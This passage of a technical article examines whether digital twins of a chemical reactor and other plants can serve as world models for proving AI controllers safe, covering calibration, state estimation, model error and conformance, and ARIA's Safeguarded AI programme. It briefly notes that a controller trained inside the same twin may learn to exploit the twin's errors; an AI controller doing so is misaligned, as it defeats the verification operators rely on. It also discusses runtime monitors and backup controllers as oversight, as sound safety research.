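# Digital twins of plants, grids and factories as models for proving AI controllers safe

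## What is a digital twin, and what would it mean to prove an AI controller safe against one?

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular physical installation, such as a factory, a power grid or a jet engine, that is kept up to date with data from the installation's sensors. Engineers use twins to predict wear, to test changes before making them and, in some plants, to decide how to run the equipment. AI safety researchers have suggested another possible use. Some want AI systems that control physical equipment to come with mathematical proofs of safety, and such a proof needs a mathematical description of the equipment. The twin of a closed, heavily instrumented facility might provide that description.

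### A reactor and its parts

One example of a plant is a chemical reactor, a stirred steel tank in which a liquid feed reacts and gives off heat. Water running through a jacket around the tank carries the heat away. The sensors are thermometers in the tank and the jacket, a pressure gauge and some flow meters. The actuators are the feed valve, the cooling-water valve and the stirrer motor. The controller is the program that reads the sensors every second or so and sets the actuators. It is usually a simple feedback rule, but here we consider an AI system in its place. Operators in a control room choose the target temperature, take samples and can override the controller by hand.

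A separate safety instrumented system has its own thermometer, logic and valves, and it shuts off the feed when the temperature passes a fixed limit, whatever the controller is doing. The plant is the entire physical installation.

Such a plant is dangerous because the reaction releases heat at a rate that climbs roughly exponentially with temperature, while the jacket removes heat only in proportion to the temperature difference across the tank wall. Above some temperature, the reaction releases heat faster than the jacket can remove it, so the contents heat faster and faster and the tank may burst. Engineers call this thermal runaway. A tank that is too cold can also be dangerous, because unreacted feed builds up in it and may react all at once when the tank warms.

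### Models, shadows and twins

An engineer can simulate this reactor without connecting the simulation to it. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins* (Zech and David, 2026) uses a classification by Werner Kritzinger and colleagues that sorts simulations by how data move between model and plant. With a digital model, people transfer data by hand in both directions. With a digital shadow, sensors feed the model automatically, but nothing goes back to the plant unless a person acts on the results. With a digital twin in the strict sense, data flow automatically both ways, so a result computed in the model can move a valve.

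For a safety proof, the inward flow matters more. Sensor data can update a model to reflect three years of scale on a reactor's jacket, whereas a model that nobody updates still describes the reactor as designed. "Twin" below therefore includes shadows. The outward flow creates one hazard. Zech and David describe twins as places to train AI as well as to run it. If an AI controller has learned inside the same twin that the proof relies on, it may have learned to exploit an error in the twin, and the proof cannot expose that error.

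Zech and David trace the idea of a digital twin to NASA's Apollo programme, whose engineers fed incoming data into simulators, or "living models", to judge a spacecraft's health. In 2002 Michael Grieves, who worked on managing products over their whole life, presented a scheme in which a stream of data joined a physical object to a virtual counterpart. John Vickers of NASA supplied the name "digital twin" in a 2010 technology roadmap, which defined it as a simulation of an as-built vehicle or system that uses physical models, sensor updates and fleet history to "mirror the life of its corresponding flying twin". "As-built" is important because two reactors built from the same drawings have different welds, pumps and histories, so each needs its own twin.

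### Where the equations come from

A physics-based twin starts from conservation laws. For the reactor, the heat balance is

$$V\rho c\,\frac{dT}{dt} = q\rho c\,(T_{in}-T) + V H k_0 e^{-E/RT}\,C - UA\,(T-T_j)$$

The left side is the rate at which the contents gain heat. The terms on the right are the heat that the incoming feed adds or absorbs, the heat of the reaction, and the heat that the jacket removes. $T$, $T_{in}$ and $T_j$ are the temperatures of the tank, feed and jacket. $C$ is the concentration of unreacted feed, and $q$ is the feed's flow. $V$, $\rho$ and $c$ are the volume, density and heat capacity of the contents, $H$ is the heat released per unit reacted, and $R$ is the gas constant. $k_0$ and $E$ determine how fast the reaction runs at a given temperature, and $UA$ measures how readily heat passes through the wall. A second balance of the same kind tracks $C$. Engineers estimate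 $k_0$, $E$ and $UA$ from measurements, which is called calibration.

A learned twin uses a statistical model fitted to operating records instead of the balances. In Zech and David's example, a jet engine's twin is a neural network for sequential data that takes in live readings and estimates the engine's remaining working life. Hybrid twins combine the two approaches. In another of Zech and David's examples, engineers built a detailed structural simulation of a port, found it too slow for real-time use, and trained a neural network on its output to replace it. A hybrid twin of the reactor might keep the heat balance and use a network only for the reaction rate.

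The difference is clearest outside the range of the recorded data. A network trained on a reactor that always ran between 75 and 85 °C has little basis for predicting what happens at 120 °C, and a safety proof is largely about temperatures like that. The exponential in the heat balance gives the twin's prediction there a physical basis, though the prediction is only as good as the estimates of $k_0$ and $E$.

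In steps of a second or so, all of these twins can take the same form:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, \theta) + w_k, \qquad y_k = h(x_k) + v_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$ (for the reactor, temperature and concentration), $u_k$ is the input that the controller sets (the valve positions) and $\theta$ contains the parameters, such as $k_0$, $E$ and $UA$. In a learned twin, $f$ is the network and $\theta$ its weights. The disturbance $w_k$ represents outside influences, like a cold batch of feed, and must also account for whatever $f$ leaves out. The second equation describes the sensors, where $h$ picks out the part of the state that they can measure and $v_k$ is measurement noise.

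The reactor in this example has thermometers but no instrument that reads concentration, so the twin has to infer $C$ from the history of temperatures and flows. A single temperature reading is not enough, because a cold tank full of unreacted feed can give the same reading as a cold tank of harmless product.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general scheme into which a twin would fit. This position paper, whose seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. It notes that a self-driving car that goes a million miles without intervention gives some evidence about its failure rate, but only while conditions stay the same, and people may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.

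Their alternative has three components. A safety specification states precisely what must not happen, or how improbable it must be. For example, the tank must never exceed 110 °C, or the probability that it does must be below one in a million per year. A world model describes mathematically how the controller's outputs affect its surroundings. A verifier then produces a proof that the controller meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, where people can read and check the proof themselves. It calls for level 8 or above for strong guarantees. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound upper bound, meaning that the true probability of failure, relative to the world model, cannot exceed it.

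The world model is needed because physical safety depends on what happens in the plant. A verifier can establish that a program never commands a valve beyond its range by examining the program alone, but whether the tank overheats also depends on what the feed and the cooling water do next. Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and to allow too many possibilities rather than too few. The model can omit effects that the specification doesn't cover. For example, a proof about temperature can leave out a corroding drain pipe, but then it offers no protection against a toxic leak from that pipe.

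The model can allow too much in two ways. It can give $w_k$ a probability distribution, or it can restrict $w_k$ only to a set $W$, in which case the verifier must check every possibility in $W$. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the set-based treatment, which they call nondeterminism, for human behaviour. In the reactor's case, the model would not try to predict the operators. It would let them open the feed valve by any amount at any moment, and the controller would have to keep the reactor safe whatever they did. But if the set is too broad, nothing can be proved, because operators who may do anything may also turn off the cooling water.

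A twin fits this scheme a little awkwardly because it is meant to change. Zech and David report that ISO 23247, the international standard for twins in manufacturing, calls for simulation models that engineers can update dynamically. A proof, however, covers a fixed $f$ and either a fixed $\theta$ or a fixed range of $\theta$ values. When new data change $UA$, a proof for the old value doesn't cover the updated twin. Either the verifier repeats its work after each update, or the original proof holds for every $\theta$ in some range and the updates stay inside it.

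### Where twins fall on the scale of world models

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it succeeded. The right-hand column below applies their scale to the reactor.

| Level | What serves as the world model | In the reactor's case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit; assumptions sit in the training data | A controller trained on old plant logs |
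| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the next temperature |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested for whether it gives human-made models enough credence | Software that proposes many sets of reactor equations and gives due weight to the textbook set |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Heat and mass balances, with stated uncertainties, that process engineers have checked line by line |
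| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | The same balances, with a proof that they allow everything the underlying physics allows |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | "The program never commands a valve beyond its range" |

A purely learned twin belongs at level 1. It may predict held-out records very well, but an auditor cannot inspect its assumptions about conditions absent from those records. The port twin's fast network also belongs at level 1, even though a physical simulation generated its training data, because the network might differ from the simulation on inputs where nobody compared them.

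A physics-based twin can reach level 3 once experts have audited its equations and the range over which they should hold. Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written world models higher, at level 4 or 5. They observe that engineers have written adequate ones in settings "where the operating environment is known or controllable", and give controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars as examples. This rating is hard to reconcile with their own definitions. Level 5 has no world model, and level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction, meaning roughly that the simplified model allows whatever the detailed physics can do from a given state. The reactor's heat balance has no such proof. Its rate law summarises experiments, and $UA$ combines the effects of the steel, the scale on the steel and the movement of the water beside it into a single number.

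Even with a level 4 model, a twin would still be needed. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that perfect knowledge of physical dynamics is not enough for safety, because safety also depends on initial conditions, which the laws of physics don't supply and people have to infer from observation. A twin's purpose is to keep track of such conditions, such as the thickness of the scale on one reactor's jacket.

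The usefulness of a hybrid twin depends on how it uses its learned part. If a network supplies the reaction rate without limit, the twin is no better than level 1 where it matters most. If engineers instead clip the network's correction to within 5 per cent of the textbook rate, and the verifier treats every value in that band as possible, the proof depends on the true rate lying inside the band rather than on the network being right about the plant. Process engineers can debate and test whether the true rate lies there. The paper allows for such mixtures, with stronger models for the engineered parts of a system and weaker ones for the people around it.

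Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. One reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens as the model gets worse. Another is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must live in a world predictable enough to model, though this reply has little bearing on a controller that only sets valves. They add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. That seems right, but an explicit assumption can still be false. A closed facility is attractive because it requires fewer assumptions, and instruments can check some of them continuously. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the relevant parts of a world model should be open to such monitoring at run time. Their sketch of a self-driving car includes monitors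 that check whether the model's assumptions still hold and a backup system that takes over when they do not.

### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, set out to build this. Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of the £59 million programme. This AI system would help build a mathematical model of a task's surroundings, check an AI agent's behaviour against it and keep the agent within agreed limits. The first of the programme's three strands would build modelling languages and proof checkers. The second would adapt frontier AI to write world models, at levels 2 to 4 of the scale, and to train controllers that a verifier could check. The third would apply the results, and the suggested early demonstrations included balancing electricity grids.

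A process plant closely matches Dalrymple's criteria for a good application. The science should be settled and the phenomenon measurable, so that the difficulty comes from how many parts the system has. Small differences in starting conditions should not make the outcome unpredictable. Existing controllers should offer a baseline, and lack of trust should be what is holding automation back. The cooled reactor meets these conditions in normal running. It comes closest to failing the starting-conditions criterion near runaway, where a degree or two can decide the outcome, and that is the region that matters for a safety proof.

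In April 2025 the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine UK teams had joined the applications strand. ARIA later stopped the machine-learning strand just before applications closed, and Dalrymple explained why in a November interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Frontier models had improved faster than Dalrymple had expected, and many of the abilities that the strand was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive without it. ARIA later also dropped the planned second round of cyber-physical applications, though it let the existing projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that rapid progress had refuted the hope that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which made defence against cyberattack more urgent.

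Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, rewrote the thesis in May 2026. Her version, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million once meant for machine learning into tools for modelling and proof, and names cybersecurity as the initial focus. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects on provably secure software and hardware. Physical plants remain among the thesis's possible domains, which include industrial process control, water treatment and grid modelling. Ammann still describes a closed-loop arrangement in which a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller are certified together. She leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027.

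ARIA changed its priorities because AI was advancing quickly, not because it had tried and failed to verify an AI controller against a twin. None of these reasons concerns the quality of plant models. But the original applications strand was supposed to end with an organisation running a safeguarded system in production, and cancelling the strand's second round removed the planned route to that test.

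### The form of the claim

ARIA's description of the proofs it wants is compact. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, a certificate should verify that "a controller composed with a world model satisfies its specification". The plant does not appear in that sentence. To bring it in, let $B_{twin}$ be the set of all histories of temperatures, flows and valve positions that the twin allows with the controller running. Let $B_{plant}$ be the set that the real reactor can produce under the same controller, and let $S$ be the histories that satisfy the specification. The argument is then

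$$B_{twin} \subseteq S \quad\text{and}\quad B_{plant} \subseteq B_{twin} \quad\text{together give}\quad B_{plant} \subseteq S$$

The verifier establishes the first inclusion. The second, which engineers call conformance, is a claim about steel and water.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to estimate how much a safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a specification proved over $n$ steps should hold in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If the reactor is modelled in one-second steps and $\epsilon$ is one in a million, the guarantee is about 92 per cent over a day (86,400 steps) and practically zero over a year. Keeping it at 99 per cent for a year would require an $\epsilon$ of about three in ten billion. These figures are lower bounds, since most departures from a model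 hurt nobody. The calculation also treats errors as independent from one second to the next, but a twin that doesn't account for scale buildup on the jacket will be wrong every second until somebody corrects it.

The proof shows only that the controller is safe if the plant behaves as the twin allows. If the plant behaves differently, the controller may still be safe, but the proof gives no reason to think so. Evidence that the plant behaves as the twin allows has to come from measurements of the plant.

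## How is a twin fitted to sensor data, and what does a good fit show?

Engineers use measurements of the plant both to fit the twin and to judge the fit. They often use the same measurements for both, which is one reason a good fit can mean less than it appears to. They must correct the sensor readings before estimating parameters from them.

### Correcting the readings

Raw readings usually contradict each other. Suppose the cooled reactor is running steadily, with a feed meter that reads 10.3 kg per minute and an outlet meter that reads 9.9. If nothing is building up in the tank, the two flows must be equal, so at least one meter is wrong. Process engineers have dealt with this since the early 1960s by data reconciliation, which looks for the smallest corrections that make mass and energy balance. It minimises

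$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\hat m_i - m_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 \quad\text{subject to the balances}$$

where $m_i$ is a reading, $\hat m_i$ its corrected value and $\sigma_i$ the typical size of that meter's random error. If $\sigma$ is 0.2 for the feed meter and 0.1 for the outlet meter, the less precise feed meter takes most of the correction, and both flows come out at 9.98.

The minimised sum can also be used to test for faulty instruments. Random error alone would push it above 3.84 only one time in twenty. Here it is 3.2, so the engineers would accept the readings. A gap of 0.5 kg per minute would give 5.0 and raise an alarm, but with only two meters the engineers couldn't tell which was faulty.

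Reconciliation assumes that the balances are true. Suppose that both meters are perfect and the reactor is leaking 0.4 kg per minute. The readings are the same as before, so they pass the test, and the procedure removes the leak from the data. Mass will then balance perfectly when anyone compares the twin with the reconciled flows. Engineers also tend to average readings over time before reconciling them, which removes noise but also fast changes, including the kind that precede a runaway. For both reasons, a test of the twin should include the raw readings.

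### Estimating the parameters

With usable data, the engineers can look for values of $k_0$, $E$ and $UA$ that make the twin agree with the plant. The oldest method is least squares, which Sung and Tuo, in *A review on computer model calibration*, write as

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \big(z_i - \eta(s_i,\theta)\big)^2$$

Here $z_i$ is a measurement (such as a tank temperature), $s_i$ describes the conditions when it was taken (such as the feed flow and valve positions), and $\eta$ is the twin's prediction under those conditions.

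Least squares yields a single best value for each parameter. Bayesian inference yields a probability distribution instead. An engineer starts with a prior distribution, perhaps that $UA$ probably lies between 1.5 and 1.9 kW per °C, and weights each value by how probable it makes the measurements:

$$p(\theta \mid z) \propto p(z \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$$

The result is called the posterior distribution. Sung and Tuo also describe history matching, which discards every parameter value whose predictions lie too far from the measurements, given the uncertainty in both. The remaining values directly give a parameter range that a safety proof can cover.

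Neither method guarantees a usable answer. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) points out that calibration is often an ill-posed problem, meaning that there may be no solution, several solutions, or one that changes greatly when the data change slightly.

### Updating the state

The reactor's temperature and concentration change from second to second, so a twin also needs a continuous estimate of its current state. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which alternates between two steps. The predict step runs the twin forward:

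$$\hat x^-_{k+1} = f(\hat x_k, u_k, \theta), \qquad P^-_{k+1} = F P_k F^{\top} + Q$$

$\hat x$ is the estimated state and $P$ is the uncertainty in it. $F$ measures how sensitive the next state is to the present one, and $Q$ is the variance of the disturbance $w_k$. When the next readings arrive, the correct step moves the estimate towards them:

$$K = P^- G^{\top}(G P^- G^{\top} + N)^{-1}, \qquad \hat x = \hat x^- + K\big(y - h(\hat x^-)\big), \qquad P = (I - KG)P^-$$

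$G$ measures how the readings respond to the state, $N$ is the variance of the sensor noise, and $y - h(\hat x^-)$ is the residual. The gain $K$ determines how much the filter corrects its prediction for a given residual. Suppose the twin predicts 80.0 °C with a standard deviation of 0.6 °C, and a thermometer whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 °C reads 81.0 °C. The gain is $0.36/(0.36+0.09) = 0.8$, so the estimate moves to 80.8 °C and its standard deviation falls to about 0.27 °C.

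The same step can correct quantities that no instrument measures. If the tank is hotter than predicted, it probably held more unreacted feed than the twin assumed. $P$ contains that correlation, so the filter also raises its estimate of the concentration. Engineers can treat $UA$ as part of the state too, so that the filter adjusts it. The equations above are exact only when $f$ and $h$ are linear and the noise is Gaussian. For larger and more nonlinear twins, the National Academies committee recommends ensemble Kalman filters or similar methods based on sampling. An ensemble Kalman filter runs many copies of the model and uses the spread among them as $P$.

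A filter can make a poor model look good. Suppose that an error in the equations makes the twin's temperature fall behind the tank's by 0.01 °C every second. With a gain of 0.8, the corrected estimate settles only 0.0025 °C from the truth, and an operator comparing the two curves will see no difference. If the twin runs for ten minutes without corrections, the same error can add up to 6 °C. No future readings are available to correct the forecast in a proof about the next ten minutes, so the relevant error is that of the uncorrected forecast.

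### When the equations leave something out

Least squares, and Bayesian inference in its simple form, assume that the twin would match the plant apart from sensor noise if only its parameters were right. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, dropped that assumption. In the notation used here, their formula is

$$z_i = \eta(s_i, \theta) + \delta(s_i) + e_i$$

Kennedy and O'Hagan treated a measurement as the model's output at the best parameters, plus a discrepancy $\delta$ that depends on the conditions, plus random noise $e_i$. (They also multiplied the model's output by a constant, which most later work sets to 1.) Because $\delta$ is unknown in advance, they gave it a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over curves that favours smooth ones. *Estimating model error* (Wilkinson, 2010) puts the same kind of term into the equation for the next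 state, where the reactor's twin would need it.

*Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan, 2014) uses a simple example to show what happens when analysts leave $\delta$ out. A machine turns effort into work. Without friction, the work would be 0.65 times the effort, but friction takes a growing share as the effort rises. The analyst's model is a straight line through the origin, which ignores friction. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) reports that fitting this line to 11 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4 gave an estimated rate of 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 measurements, the estimate was 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012. The extra data left the estimate about as wrong as before but made the analyst much more confident in it, and the true value of 0.65 was now more than six standard deviations away.

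O'Hagan's second example is closer to a reactor. An object sits in a hot medium that is cooling, so the object warms, reaches a peak and cools again. The model has the right general shape but the wrong cooling law. O'Hagan fitted it to 91 measurements from each of three periods, again without a discrepancy term. The table gives the estimates with their standard deviations.

| Period of measurement | Initial heating rate | Peak temperature |
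|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 10.57 ± 0.11 | 19.42 ± 1.55 |
| 0.2 to 2 | 11.11 ± 0.13 | 14.75 ± 0.38 |
| 0.4 to 4 | 12.77 ± 0.19 | 11.85 ± 0.08 |
| True value | 10 | 12.17 |

The data for the first two rows stop before the real peak at time 2.24, and the model badly overestimates it. In the third row, the data include the peak and the estimate is within 3 per cent, but it is an underestimate. With a safety limit of 12.0, an engineer using that fit would conclude that the peak has about a 97 per cent chance of staying below the limit, when the real object would exceed it.

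Adding the discrepancy term partly helps. In the machine example, it makes the estimate of the rate much less certain, which is an improvement, though according to O'Hagan the estimate still misses the true value. Predictions within the range of the data become good and improve with more data. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) supports this with a theoretical analysis showing that the method can give unreasonable parameter values even though its predictions of the physical response converge on the truth. Outside the range of the data, the Gaussian process is fitted without any information about $\delta$, so the prediction reverts to that of the faulty model.

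The parameters stay uncertain because, for any value of $\theta$, some curve $\delta$ makes the sum fit perfectly. Only outside knowledge can separate $\theta$ from $\delta$. In the machine's case, O'Hagan suggests building into the analysis the assumption that friction losses are zero at zero effort and increase with effort. A process engineer often has similar knowledge, for instance that scale on a jacket can only reduce heat transfer. But to extrapolate, the engineer needs to know how the discrepancy behaves in conditions the plant has never recorded, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

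### A fouled jacket or a faulty meter

Even with perfect equations, different parameter values can produce the same readings. Statisticians say that such parameters are not identifiable. Suppose that cooling water enters the reactor's jacket at 20 °C and leaves at 28 °C, that the tank is at 80 °C, and that the water meter reads 2.0 kg per second. The water in the jacket is well mixed, so all of it is at 28 °C. In steady running, the heat that the water carries away equals the heat that crosses the wall:

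$$\text{flow} \times 4.2 \times (28 - 20) = UA \times (80 - 28)$$

The 4.2 is the heat capacity of water in kJ per kg per °C. The same four readings could come from a scaled jacket or a faulty flow meter. If the meter is right, the jacket removes 67.2 kW and $UA$ is 1.29 kW per °C. The engineers measured 1.68 when the jacket was new, so they would conclude that scale has reduced its heat transfer by 23 per cent. If the jacket is still clean and $UA$ is still 1.68, it removes 87.4 kW, the true flow is 2.6 kg per second, and the meter reads 23 per cent low.

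The balance determines only the ratio of $UA$ to the true flow. A year of steady readings would give that ratio very precisely but wouldn't show whether the meter is wrong or the jacket is fouled. The difference matters for safety. If the jacket is fouled but the twin is fitted as though the meter were wrong, the twin overstates the wall's heat transfer by 30 per cent. A proof about cooling failures would then apply to a reactor with better heat transfer than the real one.

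A second flow meter would show whether the jacket is fouled or the first meter is wrong. A laboratory analysis of the product might too, since it would show how much feed had reacted and therefore how much heat the reaction had released. The operators could also make a small, sudden change in the temperature of the incoming water. With 200 kg of water in the jacket and the tank staying at 80 °C, the jacket water would complete about two-thirds of its temperature change in 87 seconds if the jacket is fouled, but in 67 seconds if the meter is wrong.

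### Data from a steady plant

Well-run plants avoid changes like that. A good controller keeps the tank near 80 °C, so five years of records may contain millions of readings but cover little more than one operating point.

Two versions of a twin can both fit the plant's records well but predict that a runaway will develop at different speeds. For example, the reaction rate depends on temperature through $e^{-E/RT}$. Suppose $E/R$ is 10,000 kelvin in the first version and 12,000 in the second, with $k_0$ chosen in each so that the rates agree at 80 °C. Between 75 and 85 °C, the two rates never differ by more than about 8 per cent. If the controller holds the tank within 1 °C of its target, they differ by less than 2 per cent, which sensor noise and small changes in the feed could easily hide. At 110 °C, the limit in the example specification, the second rate is 56 per cent higher than the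 first.

The National Academies committee considers a mainly learned twin appropriate where data are abundant and cover the conditions the decisions concern, and a mainly physics-based one where data are scarce and the twin must predict far beyond them. A reactor fits both descriptions, because there is plenty of data on normal running and almost none on accidents. The committee also warns that methods that learn their prior assumptions from existing data may represent extreme events badly, because the data lack relevant examples.

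Engineers can make the data more informative by deliberately varying the feed and the cooling, though this somewhat reduces product quality. They can't push a full-sized tank towards runaway, but they can study the reaction by heating small samples in a laboratory calorimeter, which should distinguish the two values of $E/R$ quite easily. A calorimeter can't measure the heat transfer of a particular tank's jacket, though, or how well the tank's stirrer mixes the contents when they thicken.

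### What "calibrated" means in practice

The National Academies committee distinguishes three ways of assessing a twin. Verification checks whether the code solves the model's equations correctly. Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". Uncertainty quantification estimates how large the errors in its predictions could be, from all sources combined. Verification in this sense is narrower than in a safety proof, where the verifier reasons about a controller and takes the model as given.

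Errors in the first category are unrelated to calibration, so a twin with excellent parameters can still contain them. Gunasekaran and Haverkort (2025), in *Verification of Digital Twins using Classical & Statistical Model Checking*, examined a self-driving truck's twin, which consists of several programs that exchange messages. None of the timing requirements they tested held in their exhaustive check. One program could take almost 1.4 seconds to repeat a control command, and they suggest that such delays may explain why the simulated truck hits an obstacle. They also cite an interview study in which 13 of 19 practitioners validated their twins by comparing the twin's behaviour with the real system's. How closely the two must match is then a matter of judgement or convention, and the National Academies committee found a lack of standards for reporting any of this.

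Buildings are an exception, since engineers there have an agreed numerical tolerance. Guideline 14 of ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, defines when a building simulation counts as calibrated. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) sets out the thresholds for hourly data in the 2014 edition, which many twin studies still use although a 2023 edition has replaced it. The average error, counting overestimates and underestimates as opposites, must be within 10 per cent of the mean. The scatter must be at most 30 per cent by the measure

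$$\text{CV-RMSE} = \frac{1}{\bar y}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat y_t)^2}{n - p}}$$

where $y_t$ and $\hat y_t$ are the measured and predicted values, $\bar y$ is the measured mean, $n$ is the number of hours and $p$ is the number of adjustable parameters, which the guideline sets to 1.

These tolerances are reasonable for estimating a year's energy bill, where errors in different hours partly cancel, but a safety limit has to hold in the worst hour. A model could predict the cooling load perfectly in all but seven hours of a year, underestimate it by ten times the average load in those seven, and still pass, with a scatter of about 28 per cent and an average error under 1 per cent.

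Researchers often do much better than the guideline requires. The data-centre study set a target of 5 per cent on both measures for the cooling water's return temperature. But in its test the model received the measured supply temperature, flows and heat loads as inputs, and these nearly determine the return temperature through an energy balance. Even a very good score would therefore give little evidence that the twin could predict what happens when a pump fails and the flows change. In an earlier study of a five-storey office, *Building model calibration using energy and environmental data* (2015), the calibrated model predicted hourly air temperatures to within 1.5 °C for 99.5 per cent of the year. That is impressive for an office, but the other 0.5 per cent is about 44 hours, and the figure puts no limit on the error in those hours, whereas the specification for the reactor might allow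 one failure in a million years.

Accurate predictions are also stronger evidence for a model when the data played no part in fitting it. *Real-world and simulated thermal data from 960 residential multi-zone buildings* (2026) reports simulations of two heavily instrumented test houses, using a model deliberately not tuned to them. After 15 days in March, the predicted heating energy was off by 8.5 per cent in one house and 6.9 per cent in the other, and the predicted yield of a solar heating system in the second house was off by 0.4 per cent. Because the model was untuned, this is good evidence that its physics is about right. But all three figures are errors in running totals, so overestimates at some times can cancel underestimates at others.

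Held-out data can also be too similar to the data used for fitting. *Modelling the error structure in Urban Building Energy Models* (2025) tried 1,000 random combinations of parameters on a week of heating data, kept the best one and tested it on other weeks of the same heating season. The paper acknowledges that errors measured this way may reflect the model's best potential rather than its performance in ordinary use. The equivalent for the reactor would be to fit the twin to January and test it on February, with the tank at 80 °C in both months. A more demanding test would withhold a whole range of operating conditions, for example by fitting the twin only to hours below 82 °C and testing it on the hotter ones. This still wouldn't reach 110 °C, but it would show how fast the errors grow as conditions move further from the fitting data.

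A model with a lower typical error can be the less safe one. *Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning* (2024) describes a field trial in a house where researchers ran a controller for 24 days and then found that its model had missed the real peaks in electrical power. They adjusted the physical parameters by hand, and the new version predicted the peaks much better, although its typical error rose from 1.2 to 1.4 kW. The old version had the lower error because its predictions stayed close to the average, which worked well for the many ordinary hours. The controller had saved energy even with the old model, but the researchers caution that this might not carry over to tasks such as keeping power below a set limit. Keeping a reactor below 110 °C is a task of that type.

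## When is a proof about the twin also true of the plant?

A proof about a twin also holds for the plant if the twin allows everything the plant can do. In a 2019 survey of conformance, Hendrik Roehm and colleagues reviewed ways to define this condition precisely. Plant data can show that a twin fails the condition but can never prove that the twin meets it, so engineers estimate the probability that the condition holds or check it while the plant runs.

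### The argument, step by step

Let $F(x)$ be the set of states that the twin allows one step after state $x$, with the controller running:

$$F(x) = \{\, f(x, \kappa(x), \theta) + w \;:\; \theta \in \Theta,\ w \in W \,\}$$

Here $\kappa(x)$ is what the controller does in state $x$, $\Theta$ is the range of parameter values that the proof covers, and $W$ is the set of disturbances. If the plant starts somewhere in a set $X_0$, the twin's reachable sets are

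$$R_0 = X_0, \qquad R_{k+1} = \bigcup_{x \in R_k} F(x)$$

The set $R_k$ contains every state that the twin allows after $k$ steps. $U$ is the set of unsafe states, which for the reactor means every state above 110 °C. The verifier shows that no $R_k$ overlaps $U$.

The real reactor also starts in $R_0$. Suppose that whenever it is in a state $x$, its next state lies in $F(x)$. Then if it is in $R_k$ at step $k$, it is in $R_{k+1}$ at the next step. By induction it never leaves the reachable sets, so it never enters $U$. The verifier can't check the assumption about the next state, because that assumption is about the real reactor.

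Reachable sets cover a fixed number of steps. For a guarantee without a time limit, the verifier looks for an invariant set $I$, which contains $X_0$, doesn't overlap $U$, and satisfies $F(x) \subseteq I$ for every $x$ in $I$. Suppose that the controller removes a tenth of the tank's deviation $d$ from 80 °C every minute, and that disturbances add or subtract at most 0.5 °C:

$$d_{k+1} = 0.9\,d_k + w_k, \qquad |w_k| \le 0.5$$

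The deviations from −5 to 5 °C form an invariant set, because $0.9 \times 5 + 0.5 = 5$. A tank that starts between 75 and 85 °C stays in that range as long as the disturbances do not exceed their bound.

A twin that gives a single prediction for each situation has only $w = 0$ in $W$, so a proof about it applies to the plant only if the plant matches it exactly, and no plant does. Suppose such a twin is never wrong by more than 0.1 °C and predicts a peak of 109.95 °C. The proof that the twin stays below 110 °C is correct, but the real peak could be 110.05 °C. A much cruder model that predicts 100 °C, with a correct error bound of 5 °C, is enough to prove that the tank stays below the limit, because the real peak can be at most 105 °C.

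*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes conformance as both necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties. Without it, the plant can reach some output that the model can't, so a proof that the model never reaches that output would be false of the plant. A particular proof may still be true of a plant that doesn't conform, but only by luck or because the proof had some margin.

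### When the plant has more variables than the twin

The real reactor has a temperature at every point in the tank, whereas the twin has a single $T$. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this in their definition of a sound abstraction. They link each detailed state $x$ to a set $a(x)$ of simplified states that can stand for it. Without the probabilities in their version, the condition is

$$s \in a(x) \ \text{ and } \ x \to x' \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{some } s' \in F(s) \text{ is in } a(x')$$

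where $x \to x'$ means that the plant can move from $x$ to $x'$ in one step. Whatever the plant does, the model has a matching move.

For a proof about the model to hold for the plant, $a$ must also link every unsafe state of the plant only to unsafe states of the model. If $a$ replaces all the temperatures in the tank with their average, for example, a hot spot of 115 °C beside a stalled stirrer can count as safe because the average is 95 °C.

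*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) distinguishes three strengths of conformance, which transfer different kinds of specification. The right-hand column gives examples for the reactor.

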